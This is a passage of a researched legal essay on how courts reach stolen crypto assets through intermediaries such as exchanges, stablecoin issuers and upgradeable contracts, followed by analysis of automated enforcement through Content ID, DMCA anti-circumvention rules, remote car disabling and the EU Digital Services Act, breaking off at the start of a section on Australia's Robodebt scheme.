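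The order preserved the creditors' claim and would give them an opponent that was easier to pursue. Aave LLC is an ordinary American company, while nobody had settled what "Arbitrum DAO" was in law or who would go to prison if it was in contempt. Aave Labs' amended *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) followed the order closely. The earlier version would have sent the ether to a wallet shared by four organisations. ARB holders had backed it in a preliminary vote with 182 million tokens, about 91% of the total according to MEXC's *Arbitrum's $71M ETH Cleared for Aave Transfer* (2026). The amended version would send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, which could not use it without the court's permission. The formal vote and the waiting periods after it take about 35 days by the count of the newsletter Bankless, whereas nine people had moved the same ether in one transaction.

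In another order, filed on 13 May, Garnett found that Aave had not adequately shown how the restraint would cause the losses it predicted. According to Index.vn, she asked both sides how theft differs from fraud under the relevant law, whether the hackers had ever acquired an ownership interest, which creditors came first, and whether Aave or Arbitrum could identify individual victims well enough to distribute the money. Briefs were due on 22 May, and MEXC reported that the next hearing would be around 5 June. Press coverage thinned out after that, and it remains unclear whether she has ruled on ownership or whether the ether ever reached Aave.

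### Control attracts claims

While the ether sat at the attacker's address, North Korea's creditors had no one they could usefully serve with court papers. According to the newsletter Unchained, the council's emergency action "brought the assets within reach of U.S. courts." The creditors were already pursuing whoever could move assets. In a February 2026 court letter (Docket Alarm, 2026), they and holders of judgments against Iran were seeking tokens issued by Circle and Tether, the two largest stablecoin companies, which can freeze their own coins.

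A group may become the target of a court order without ever having used its power to change the record. In 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a lending application, to recover stolen assets by exploiting a weakness in its own contracts that it had apparently never intended as a means of control. By contrast, a creditor who wanted a fork of Ethereum would have to find and persuade thousands of operators in many countries, because no single defendant could carry one out.

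This gives builders a reason to hold no such power, or at least to say that they hold none. A group that really cannot intervene has a good response to a court order, but it also cannot help the victims of a theft. Denying control is risky when the group does have it, and Aave's terms show that even a sincere denial can be used against the people who wrote it. Intervening early is also risky because, as Travers Smith warns, investigators may trace stolen assets to the wrong address, and the innocent owner could then sue both the recipient and the people who moved the assets.

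The council used the power again at the end of October 2026, after thieves took a reported $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (Basis Desk, *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack*, 2026). It moved about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB by the same method. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an ordinary check afterwards would have missed the change because the Inbox had its original code back before the transaction ended. Only the event log showed that anyone had touched it. On other networks built with Arbitrum's software, the network's owner, which may be one company, has the same power.

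Lawyers were involved much earlier this time. Binance asked ARB holders on 5 November to return the assets. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December, 160.6 million ARB had been cast in favour, above the 150 million needed, and that voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. The transfer can go ahead only if it complies with any legal restraints and if agreements protect the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the company that develops Arbitrum's software from the cost of claims against them. An Abu Dhabi court issued an injunction in the Binance case on 18 November, and Basis Desk lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected by the court's latest ruling.

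## Can a court reach assets that are controlled by code?

Courts give orders to people and companies, and anyone who disobeys risks a fine or prison for contempt of court. A judge cannot threaten a program this way, so to reach an asset on a blockchain, a court needs someone who can move or block the asset, whom its officers can find, and who has something to lose.

A court can try to compel the thief who holds the private key, but even prison doesn't always work. Prosecutors in the Bavarian town of Kempten seized a wallet holding more than 1,700 bitcoin from a man who had secretly installed mining software on other people's computers. He served a sentence of more than two years without giving prosecutors the password. Thieves who are in hiding or in North Korea have even less reason to cooperate. Claimants therefore mostly pursue intermediaries, who did not steal the assets and usually want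 to stay in business.

### Exchanges

Exchanges are the easiest for a court to deal with. They hold the private keys for their customers' assets, generally know who the customers are, and have offices and licences to protect. If stolen tokens reach an exchange account, the exchange can lock the account without changing anything on the blockchain.

Claimants often first want to find out who received their stolen assets. English courts can issue a Bankers Trust order, which requires an innocent institution to reveal who received stolen property, and in 2020 they issued one against Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Hong Kong has followed. In 2025 a court there lifted an injunction over assets in a Binance wallet but still ordered Binance to disclose information, with the claimant paying Binance's costs. The law firm Davis Polk notes that Binance had already taken its own steps to make a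 freezing order unnecessary.

Claimants use two main orders to stop assets from being moved. A freezing order stops a defendant from disposing of his assets up to a set value, whether or not they came from the theft. A proprietary injunction covers particular assets that the claimant says are hers, and it can bind people who did nothing wrong because the claim follows the property. In a 2021 English case described by the law firm Fieldfisher, claimants who had lost more than $2.6 million sought both orders against unknown fraudsters. The judge distinguished the fraudsters from people who had received the assets without paying full price, and from people who had no reason to suspect anything.

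Stolen tokens become hard to trace once an exchange pools its customers' deposits. Suppose a thief deposits 100 stolen tokens, the exchange moves them into a wallet with a million others, and the thief later withdraws 100 different tokens. The exchange may have given full value for the stolen tokens without knowing where they came from, which is a defence to a property claim. In *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (2023), the High Court of England and Wales lifted an injunction against Binance because the claimant had not properly explained this possible defence to the judge who granted it.

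### Stablecoin issuers

An issuer can freeze a stolen token even while the thief holds the private key. The smart contracts behind the two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, keep a list of blocked addresses and reject any transfer whose sender is on it. Only keys that the issuer controls can add an address. The thief's signature is still valid and the blockchain still processes the request, but the transfer fails.

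Tether can also undo the theft. If a blocked address holds one million USDT, Tether can cancel those tokens and create another million at an address belonging to the victim or the police. This is the full reversal that the borrower in the wrong-price loan wanted from the stranger, but it doesn't require the holder's signature. Tether can do this because a stablecoin is a promise by a company, and the company decides whom it will pay.

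Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime. The analytics firm AMLBot counted $3.3 billion frozen by Tether at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, and $109 million frozen by Circle at 372. Part of the gap is that Tether has more tokens in circulation, but Tether also often acts when police ask, while Circle generally waits for a legal obligation. In 2025, the US Department of Justice thanked Tether for its "proactive assistance" when announcing the department's largest seizure from cryptocurrency confidence scams.

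Quick freezes can harm people whom the police wrongly suspect. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued Tether in 2025 over $44.7 million in tokens that Tether had frozen at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone argued that the police should have used the formal channels for foreign requests, where a court could have checked their grounds. Slow freezes give suspects time to move their tokens, and even a fast issuer can act too late. Tether's freezes need several signatures, and the first appears on the public blockchain before the last. AMLBot found that holders had used this gap to move about $78 million out of addresses that Tether was about to block.

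Courts matter most once assets are frozen and several parties claim them. In July 2023 someone drained much of the Multichain bridge, and Circle froze about $63 million of the USDC at three addresses. Liquidators in Singapore later took charge of the company behind the bridge, while American investors pursued the same tokens in New York. In October 2025 a New York bankruptcy judge ordered Circle to keep the tokens frozen while the liquidators pursued their claim. Circle, an American company with strong reason to obey, could comply by leaving the three addresses on its list of frozen accounts.

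### A key the company did not know it had

Some lending and trading programs have no issuer but do have upgrade keys. The English case *Tai Mo Shan v Oazo Apps* (2023) concerned the proceeds of a theft from another bridge, Wormhole, which lost tokens worth about $320 million in February 2022. Jump Crypto, a trading firm that backed Wormhole, replaced the money, and its affiliate Tai Mo Shan then looked for the thief's assets.

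The thief had put some of the stolen assets into Maker, a lending program on Ethereum, as collateral for a loan. He managed the loan through Oasis, an application built by an English company, Oazo Apps. Oasis offered an automatic service that bought or sold collateral when prices moved, and to use it he had to give its smart contracts permission to operate his account. Any four of the twelve people who held keys for Oasis could together replace those contracts.

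On 21 February 2023 the High Court ordered Oazo to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. The key holders briefly gave signing power to a third party whom the court had authorised, and new code used a permission the thief had granted to move his collateral into a wallet that Tai Mo Shan controlled. After Tai Mo Shan repaid his loan of about $78 million, the recovery was worth about $140 million. If the thief had used Maker directly and watched the prices himself, Oazo would have had no code it could upgrade to reach his collateral.

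Oazo said that this was possible only because of a previously unknown vulnerability in the design of its keys. That understates Oazo's control, since its key holders, like Arbitrum's council, could always have replaced the code. The order was still unusual, because the court in effect told Oazo to exploit a flaw in its own product, whereas judges normally tell defendants to use powers they have.

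The facts strongly support the order. Nobody seriously disputed that the assets were stolen, the defendant was an English company, and the order covered only one thief's holdings. But a later claim might go unchallenged. Someone who uses a blockchain address to stay anonymous will not come to court to dispute the claim, so the judge may hear only from the person who wants the assets and from a company with little reason to resist. Other Oasis users had believed that only they could move their collateral, and they learned from the news that this was false.

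### The Binance theft

The largest test so far of what courts can reach began on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance wallets on ten blockchains. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Binance reimbursed its customers and then sought, as a claimant, the kind of court orders it had resisted for years.

Binance went to the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone that applies English common law. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, these courts settled only in 2025 that they could make worldwide freezing orders in support of enforcement proceedings. On 18 November Justice William Stone granted a worldwide freezing order against the unidentified thieves, covering assets worth up to $6.5 billion. Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*, reports that Binance also obtained proprietary injunctions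 and orders to hand over assets against several categories of unidentified people.

Other orders apply to named companies that hold some of the stolen assets but that Binance does not accuse of wrongdoing. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the court told 18 firms to keep the tokens frozen, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. The order also protects these companies, because a company that freezes tokens on its own initiative may face a claim from their real owner, as Arbitrum's council might. Malinga notes that many such businesses need formal legal authority before they can return anything.

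Basis Desk reported that on 1 December the court backed a six-week deadline for handing over the assets. A company can meet that deadline by signing a transfer, but Arbitrum's token holders, whose council had frozen some of the stolen ether, had to hold a vote and go through a waiting period first.

#### Serving papers on an address

A court normally will not punish a defendant for breaking an order unless he has received notice of it, and Binance did not know who or where the defendants were. The court therefore let Binance's lawyers serve the papers through the blockchains. On 1 December they sent tiny amounts of bitcoin to 23,444 addresses, according to *幣安遭竊63億美元追查北韓駭客 首創發送比特幣微額交易送達法院禁令* (方, 2026). Each transaction carried a link to a notice in English, Korean and Chinese, which led to some 160 pages of court documents.

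Judges in both New York and London let claimants serve papers by sending tokens to a wallet in 2022, though not on this scale. Sensible people do not click on links in unexpected payments from strangers, because thieves use the same trick, so they may not read the notice. A North Korean hacker who did read it would have little reason to worry about contempt proceedings in Abu Dhabi.

The notices are meant for whoever receives the assets next, because somebody who buys an asset honestly, for a fair price and without knowing of any claim, can often keep it. Binance's lawyers also maintain a list of about 26,000 addresses that hold stolen assets, and update it as the thieves move them. An exchange that has the list can no longer say that it did not know. 方 adds that third parties who knowingly help to move the assets risk contempt of court. That threat is strongest against firms with business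 in Abu Dhabi. A court abroad would normally have to recognise an order of this kind before it bound a company there, although an exchange that wants to keep its licence may comply before then.

#### What was frozen and what was not

The United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion by 23 November, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). On the same day, it asked a court to order the forfeiture of over $1.1 billion of this, which would transfer ownership to the government. Officials described the action as part of an effort to return the money to Binance.

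A Secret Service official said that investigators had identified and frozen stolen funds within minutes of the hack. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that platforms had frozen $2.7 billion by 12 November, six days before the Abu Dhabi order. The two totals may not count quite the same things, but most of the freezing clearly happened before Justice Stone had signed anything, and companies did it because investigators or Binance asked them to. The courts' main job is to decide what happens to the money next.

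The thieves had meanwhile been converting assets that somebody could freeze into bitcoin, which nobody can freeze because it has no issuer, no upgrade keys and no list of blocked addresses. The addresses that received notices held 21,543 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Seeks Global Freeze Order for 23,444 Addresses Holding 21,543 Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026), which was worth about $1.3 billion that day. About 85% of it was at 19 addresses that the FBI had already flagged, according to CoinLab's *Binance serves court notices to 23,000+ bitcoin addresses* (2026). Most of the rest came from swapping stolen ether and other tokens through THORChain, a service that exchanges assets between blockchains without checking customers' identities.

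Anyone can see where more than a billion dollars in stolen bitcoin is held, and a court has ordered its holders to surrender it, but only someone with the private keys can move it. The order may still make the bitcoin worth less to the thieves, since the large exchanges will refuse it and a buyer who accepts it will want a discount. However, North Korea has laundered stolen bitcoin before, and it can wait.

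### Can developers be made to help?

The only people left to sue over the bitcoin are those who write or run the network's software. The best-known attempt came from Tulip Trading, a company belonging to Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to be Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. Tulip said it owned 111,000 bitcoin, then worth about $4.5 billion, and that hackers had destroyed its only copies of the private keys. It sued 16 developers of Bitcoin and three related networks in London, asking for software that would let it move its coins again.

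The legal question was whether developers owe owners a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee or a company director owes. A High Court judge stopped the claim in 2022 because it had, in the judge's view, no real prospect of success. The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that, if Tulip was right about the facts, a small and identifiable group controlled the software and made decisions on behalf of everyone who had entrusted property to it. He found it at least arguable that this group had to act in the owners' interests, and that this might include writing code to return coins to an owner who had lost the keys. He left it to a trial to decide whether the duty existed.

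The developers said Tulip had the facts wrong, because they could publish a change to Bitcoin but could not make users install it. A duty of loyalty is also hard to apply when owners want different things, and many people hold bitcoin because nobody can reassign it.

The trial never took place. In March 2024 another judge ruled in a different case that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, and he later found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale. Tulip dropped its claim soon afterwards. The appeal ruling still stands as a warning to developers, but no court has tested it with a claimant who could prove he owned the coins. The ruling would probably have more effect on a young network where five people decide every change than on Bitcoin.

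Giving control of a program to a large group does not necessarily put it beyond a court's reach either. The founders of bZx, a trading platform, transferred control to a DAO, later called Ooki, and told its members that this would protect it from regulators. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO itself and served it through the help chat on its website. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 a federal judge in California ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The smart contracts kept running, but ordinary customers used them through the website, and the companies hosting it could obey a court order.

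### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash comes closest to a system with no controller. It is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that hides where ether came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret code. Later, she can withdraw 10 ether to a new address by proving mathematically that she knows a valid code, without showing which of the 10-ether deposits was hers. The founders could originally change the main contracts, but they permanently gave up that power in May 2020, after more than 1,100 people helped generate the system's cryptographic settings.

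In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. This made it illegal for Americans to use its smart contracts. Six users sued, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. They wanted privacy for ordinary reasons, and one had wanted to donate to Ukraine without risking Russian retaliation.

In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, who had challenged US sanctions on it. The statute behind the sanctions lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Don Willett wrote that property must be something a person can own, and that owning a thing means being able to keep others away from it. Nobody could do that with Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts,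 which North Korea could still use despite the sanctions.

The Treasury argued that its regulations define property broadly enough to include contracts and services. The court answered that a contract needs a second party who agrees to it, and these programs had no one to do so. It also held that a program is a tool someone may use to provide a service, not a service itself. The court said Congress would have to fill any gap in the 1977 statute.

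The reasoning is convincing as a reading of the word "property", but it is narrower than some of its supporters suggested. It does not protect contracts that somebody can change, and it does not prevent Congress from banning the use of a program that nobody owns. It also gives developers another reason to discard the keys that let them change their contracts.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. A month later, a judge in Texas barred the department from enforcing the original sanctions. One of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list in his own name.

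#### The people who wrote it

Criminal courts have been less willing to accept loss of control as a defense. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another of the founders, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He said he could not have stopped criminals from using a program that no one could change. The judges replied that he had helped design it that way and should have built in a means of acting against abuse if he had wanted one. He appealed.

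American prosecutors charged the third founder, Roman Storm, over much the same conduct. They focused on what the founders still controlled after 2020, such as the website most people used to access the mixer, and on the money the founders made from a related token. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions.

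Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new licensing charges of this kind over truly decentralised software that never takes custody of users' money. But the department did not drop Storm's case. In March 2026 prosecutors asked for an October retrial on the two undecided charges, while Storm's lawyers were asking the judge to throw out the conviction.

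*Van Loon* and the two prosecutions are more consistent than they seem, because a court can hold that nobody owns a program and still punish a person for what he did in building, promoting and profiting from it. But punishing him doesn't change the program. Tornado Cash kept accepting deposits through both trials, so prosecutions like these work mainly by discouraging future developers, possibly including honest developers of privacy software.

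### The people who add the blocks

The computers that add blocks to a blockchain also belong to people and companies, who have to obey the law. After the 2022 sanctions, several of the specialists who assemble Ethereum's blocks began leaving out transactions involving Tornado Cash. MEV Watch, a website that tracked the practice, found that the share of blocks passing through relays that filtered them reached 79% in November 2022. It fell to around 30% during 2023, as validators switched to relays that did not filter.

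Excluding sanctioned transactions from 79% of blocks had very little effect. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a transaction needs only one willing producer. If 79% of blocks are closed to it, it waits on average for just under five blocks, or about 57 seconds. If 99% were closed, the average wait would be 20 minutes. A 2023 study led by the Ethereum researcher Anton Wahrstätter measured an increase in the average time to process a sanctioned transaction, from about 16 seconds in August 2022 to about 29 in November.

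The same arithmetic applies to the stolen bitcoin. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so if companies with 90% of the network's computing power refused to process transactions from the 23,444 addresses, the thieves would wait an average of 100 minutes. To keep them out altogether, companies with a majority of the computing power would also have to reject any block containing such a transaction. That would be a soft fork, like the one Ethereum's developers abandoned in 2016.

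Few miners have been willing to filter out transactions from particular addresses. In November 2023 a developer noticed that F2Pool, one of the largest groups of bitcoin miners, was leaving out transactions from sanctioned addresses. Its co-founder Chun Wang said that he would switch the filter off until the community had agreed on the matter. Ethereum's developers have been preparing a change, known as FOCIL, that would make such filtering harder. Randomly chosen validators would list pending transactions, and the rest of the network would reject a block that left them out without good reason. An American validator who obeyed a court order to ignore an address would then risk having its blocks rejected.

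## What happens when companies enforce rules automatically, without a court?

Companies were enforcing rules with software before blockchains existed. YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID, dates from 2007, two years before Bitcoin. By then, some American dealers were already fitting cars with a device that kept them from starting if the buyer missed a payment. The number of claims Content ID makes against videos in two minutes exceeds the number of addresses Tether froze in three years.

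Normally, someone who wants a court to stop another person has to sue, pay a lawyer and prove the case. When software enforces a rule, the video is already blocked or the car already won't start, and the person who objects has to sue instead. Most of these disputes are worth less than a lawsuit costs, so whoever would have to sue often gives up, even when they are right.

### Digital locks

Film companies encrypt discs and streams so that they play only on approved devices. The encryption stops a teacher who wants a half-minute clip for a lesson just as it stops a pirate, although American copyright law may allow the teacher's clip. Under the fair use doctrine, people can use protected works without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. Judges decide case by case, considering the purpose of the use, how much of the work is used and the effect on the market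 for the original.

The teacher could show the clip and argue fair use if the studio sued her, but she has to break the encryption first, which section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 generally forbids. The section also bans making or selling tools for doing so. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breaking encryption. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), decided by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Cornelia Pillard gave the example of a director who puts real news footage of the September 11 attacks into a drama. The footage may be fair use, but the director could still be liable for breaking the encryption to get a good copy. Section 1201 punishes people for overriding code, although states have looked for ways to override it themselves on blockchains.

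Congress allowed for exceptions to the ban on breaking locks, and every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts particular uses. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the exemptions up for renewal, which include using film excerpts in documentaries, noncommercial videos and teaching. On 28 October 2026 the Office proposed to renew all but one of the exemptions for 2027 to 2030, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Opponents objected to the remaining one, for repairing medical devices, so its supporters will have to make their case again. The exemptions don't cover tools, so even if a teacher is allowed to break the lock on a DVD, nobody is allowed to sell her a program that does it.

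Matthew Green, a computer scientist who looks for security flaws, and Andrew Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for editing protected video streams, argued that the law violated free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected their challenge in August 2024. Pillard wrote that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work, and that a theatre critic, for example, can't ignore a theatre's ban on photography. She also argued that exemptions announced in advance may discourage lawful uses less than the fair use defence does, because a director knows before filming whether her use is allowed.

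That is true for uses on the list, but it doesn't help anyone whose use nobody had thought of when the Librarian last drew it up. Flexible doctrines like fair use exist for those cases. The comparison with the theatre is also weaker when somebody owns the locked thing and only wants to repair it. Pillard answered that repairing a device is not speech, so the First Amendment does not protect it. This answers the constitutional claim but doesn't settle whether the ban is a good idea.

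Courts disagree about how far the ban reaches. In 2004 another appeals court, ruling on a garage door opener, held that it covers only lock-breaking with a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. No other federal appeals court had adopted that reading when Pillard ruled. In January 2026 a California judge, Virginia DeMarchi, let the YouTuber Christopher Cordova pursue a section 1201 claim against someone who made videos criticising his. Anyone can watch Cordova's videos, but YouTube scrambles the addresses of its video streams to prevent downloading. TorrentFreak's *‘Ripping’ Clips for YouTube Reaction Videos can Violate the DMCA, Court Rules* (2026) quotes her as writing that whether the public may view the videos "is immaterial".

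The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, objects that almost everything on the web now reaches users through some such technique, so a platform's design preferences could become federal law. The court ruled only that the claim could go ahead. The defendant denies using a downloading tool, and his lawyer points out that people can copy a video by recording the screen.

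### How Content ID works

YouTube owns Content ID, and no statute specifically governs it. A film studio or record label gives YouTube a reference file, and software compares every upload with these files. If it finds a match, it makes a claim and does what the owner chose in advance, such as blocking the video or collecting its advertising revenue. In 2025 owners collected the revenue in over 90% of claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 owners used the system, but they accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site.

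One bad reference file can lead to wrongful claims against many channels. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public domain footage of a Mars rover from NASA in a reference file. Content ID then made claims against other channels using the same footage, including NASA's own.

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can go through several stages. TorrentFreak gives these figures for 2025:

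| Stage | Who decides | Figures for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Software | 2,502,941,368 claims |
| Dispute | The claimant, within 30 days | 12,840,608 disputes (0.51% of claims); uploaders won 67.42% |
| Appeal | The claimant, within 7 days | Uploaders won 75% |
| Counter-notice | A court, if the claimant sues | 10,698 claims; fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit |

On YouTube, the claimant judges both the dispute and the appeal. To reject an appeal, the claimant has to file a formal removal request, which can put a strike against the uploader's channel. Three strikes can close the channel. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice. If YouTube accepts it, the claimant has ten business days to show that it has gone to court, or the video goes back up.

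An uploader who disputes a claim through every stage can force the claimant to sue or drop it, and claimants almost never sue. Some of them presumably had good cases that weren't worth the expense. Uploaders with good cases face the same problem at every earlier stage.

### What a low dispute rate proves

YouTube and copyright owners can cite the 0.51% dispute rate as some evidence that nearly all claims are right, because most people who put a hit song in a video know they don't own it. But uploaders also leave wrong claims alone. The video usually stays up, and an uploader whose channel earns no advertising money loses no income. Others don't know how to dispute a claim, or fear a copyright strike. In the second half of 2023, uploaders appealed only 6% of the disputes they had lost.

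The 67% covers only the claims that uploaders chose to dispute, presumably the ones that looked wrong to them, so it is a poor guide to the rest. Uploaders also win whenever the owner misses the 30-day deadline, and an owner may let a valid claim lapse because one video earns very little. If every dispute that uploaders won concerned a wrong claim, there were about 8.7 million wrong claims in 2025, or 0.35% of the total, but the true number could be many times higher.

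In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert describe an independent test of Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system, in which they uploaded several thousand videos in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone, which they attribute to copyright trolls, people who claim rights they don't have. It also missed 45% of the videos it should have flagged. The matching technology worked well, and they blame YouTube's rules about who gets access to the system.

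The share of claims that are wrong can be much lower than 45%. If 100 of every 1,000 uploaded videos with music use music that nobody is entitled to claim, then at the test's rates Content ID would wrongly claim 45 of those and rightly claim 495 of the other 900, so about 8% of its claims would be wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 used such music, about 0.8% of claims would be wrong, which is still more than uploaders dispute. These figures are only a rough guide, because real uploads may contain fewer of the works that trolls target than the test did. But they show that a dispute rate of half a percent doesn't rule out many uncontested errors.

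Challenging a wrongful removal in court is also difficult. American law lets people sue a copyright owner who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement. In 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled against Channel 781 News, a group of citizen journalists who had sued over takedown notices. The court held that a notice may rest on a sincere belief in infringement, even an unreasonable one (Gedlu, 2026, *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*). Gedlu writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents the journalists and plans to appeal. Under this ruling, a careless claimant faces little risk from a lawsuit, and one that uses automated software perhaps faces even less, since software has no beliefs for a plaintiff to prove insincere.

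### Cars that stop for a missed payment

Rashida Redd of Pottstown, Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy after her husband's heart surgery and then leased a used Pontiac for $94 a week. *For Some High-Risk Auto Buyers, Repo Man Is a High-Tech Gadget*, a 2006 Los Angeles Times article, described her lease. After each payment, she typed a six-digit code into a box under the dashboard, and the box flashed green if she had paid. If she missed a payment, the car wouldn't start. Some lenders now lock phones bought on credit in a similar way.

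Lenders in the United States could already repossess a car without going to court. Section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, allows this if the lender proceeds "without breach of the peace". The code doesn't define the phrase, and states interpret it differently. According to *Legal Implications of the Self-Repossessing Automobile* (2023), Ohio's courts ask mainly whether the lender's conduct was likely to provoke violence. In a 1970 case, the state's supreme court found a breach where the lender's agents refused to stop and leave the borrower's property when told to.

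The law gives a borrower an easy way to object when a lender tries to repossess her car. She can tell the repossession agent to leave, and if he has to go, the lender will probably need a judge. She loses this protection if the lender disables the car remotely, because there is no agent to send away. The law can still forbid disabling the car, but she has to sue the lender to enforce the ban, and she may have no way to get to court without the car.

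In *Automating Repossession*, the law professor Juliet Moringiello concludes that commercial law does not clearly settle whether a lender may disable a car. The Uniform Commercial Code lets lenders make "equipment" unusable, but its definition of equipment excludes goods bought mainly for personal or family use. A handful of states have legislated on the practice. California requires certain used-car dealers to disclose the disabling device, warn buyers before using it and let them start the car for at least 24 hours in an emergency.

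The devices can benefit borrowers. They let dealers lend to people whom banks turn down, and a borrower who falls behind gets her car back as soon as she pays, without the cost of a tow or an auction. Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* says that most devices warn the driver well in advance and that lenders usually disable cars in the early hours. It also expresses impatience with questions about the mother who has to take a sick child to hospital at two in the morning. For such emergencies, the largest maker, Passtime, offered a remote control that gives the borrower a 24-hour reprieve, according to the Consumers Council of Missouri's *Starter Cut-off Devices Keep Car Payments Coming But Scare Consumers*.

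These safeguards work only if the lender uses them. In 2013 Erin Hayes of North Carolina forgot a payment, and her car beeped loudly and would not start when she tried to drive home from work. The lender had installed the device without telling her, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018).

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to make these decisions easier to challenge. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, still lets platforms use software to remove content and suspend accounts, but they must give reasons for each decision, including the rule they applied and whether they used automation. Users can then complain to the platform for free, and software alone may not decide the complaint. (The general right to human review of automated decisions comes from data protection law.) If the complaint fails, users can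 go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, at little or no cost.

Complaining to the platform often works. The European Commission's February 2026 review, *Two years Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, found that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. As with YouTube's disputes, users choose what to appeal, so that rate may not hold for all moderation decisions. The review also found that in the first half of 2025 platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, and the rest because someone had reported illegal content.

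Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the newest figures from a dispute body, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, mostly about Facebook and Instagram, and made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of those cases, and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 72%, the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform didn't send the content, so those decisions don't show whether the platform was right.

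The 59% also combines two opposite complaints. In more than 2,100 cases, users wanted the platform to remove something, such as hate speech, and the Centre agreed with them 63% of the time. The Centre also overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove a user's own content. So the evidence that platforms remove too much comes from a few hundred cases, and the Centre found more often that they had removed too little. Users can also choose between dispute bodies, which gives each body some reason to side with them.

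People who lose their accounts have done worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the Centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150, and sided with the user in 35% of those. The Centre says platforms are unable or unwilling to send the content in the vast majority of account disputes, and in some they say they can't find it. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, an October 2025 report in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. YouTube has since begun to send some content.

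The Centre does not take copyright disputes, so it can't help a European uploader with a Content ID claim. A separate EU copyright directive requires large video platforms to have a person review complaints about blocked uploads. Platforms must engage with the dispute bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions, and the Centre still gets no consistent data on whether they do. In one case, TikTok restored a Romanian user's post after the Centre found that it wasn't hate speech. If a platform ignores a decision, it is up to the user to take it to court.

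## How have courts dealt with automated decisions by governments?

Unlike a private platform such as YouTube blocking a video, a government agency needs legal authority to take someone's money. A person who objects to an agency's automated decision can therefore ask a court whether any law allowed the agency to decide that way. They can also complain that the agency gave them no reasons or no hearing. Many cases depend on who has to prove that the software was right or wrong, and governments sometimes argue that there was no decision for the court to review.

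Some statutes directly address whether agencies may automate decisions. Since 2017, German law has allowed an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has no discretion in the matter. Australia's social security legislation lets the department use computer programs to make its decisions, so automation alone did not make the Robodebt scheme unlawful.

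### Robodebt

From July 2015, Australia's welfare department compared the earnings people had reported with tax office records. Benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the department took people's total earnings for a longer period and spread them evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

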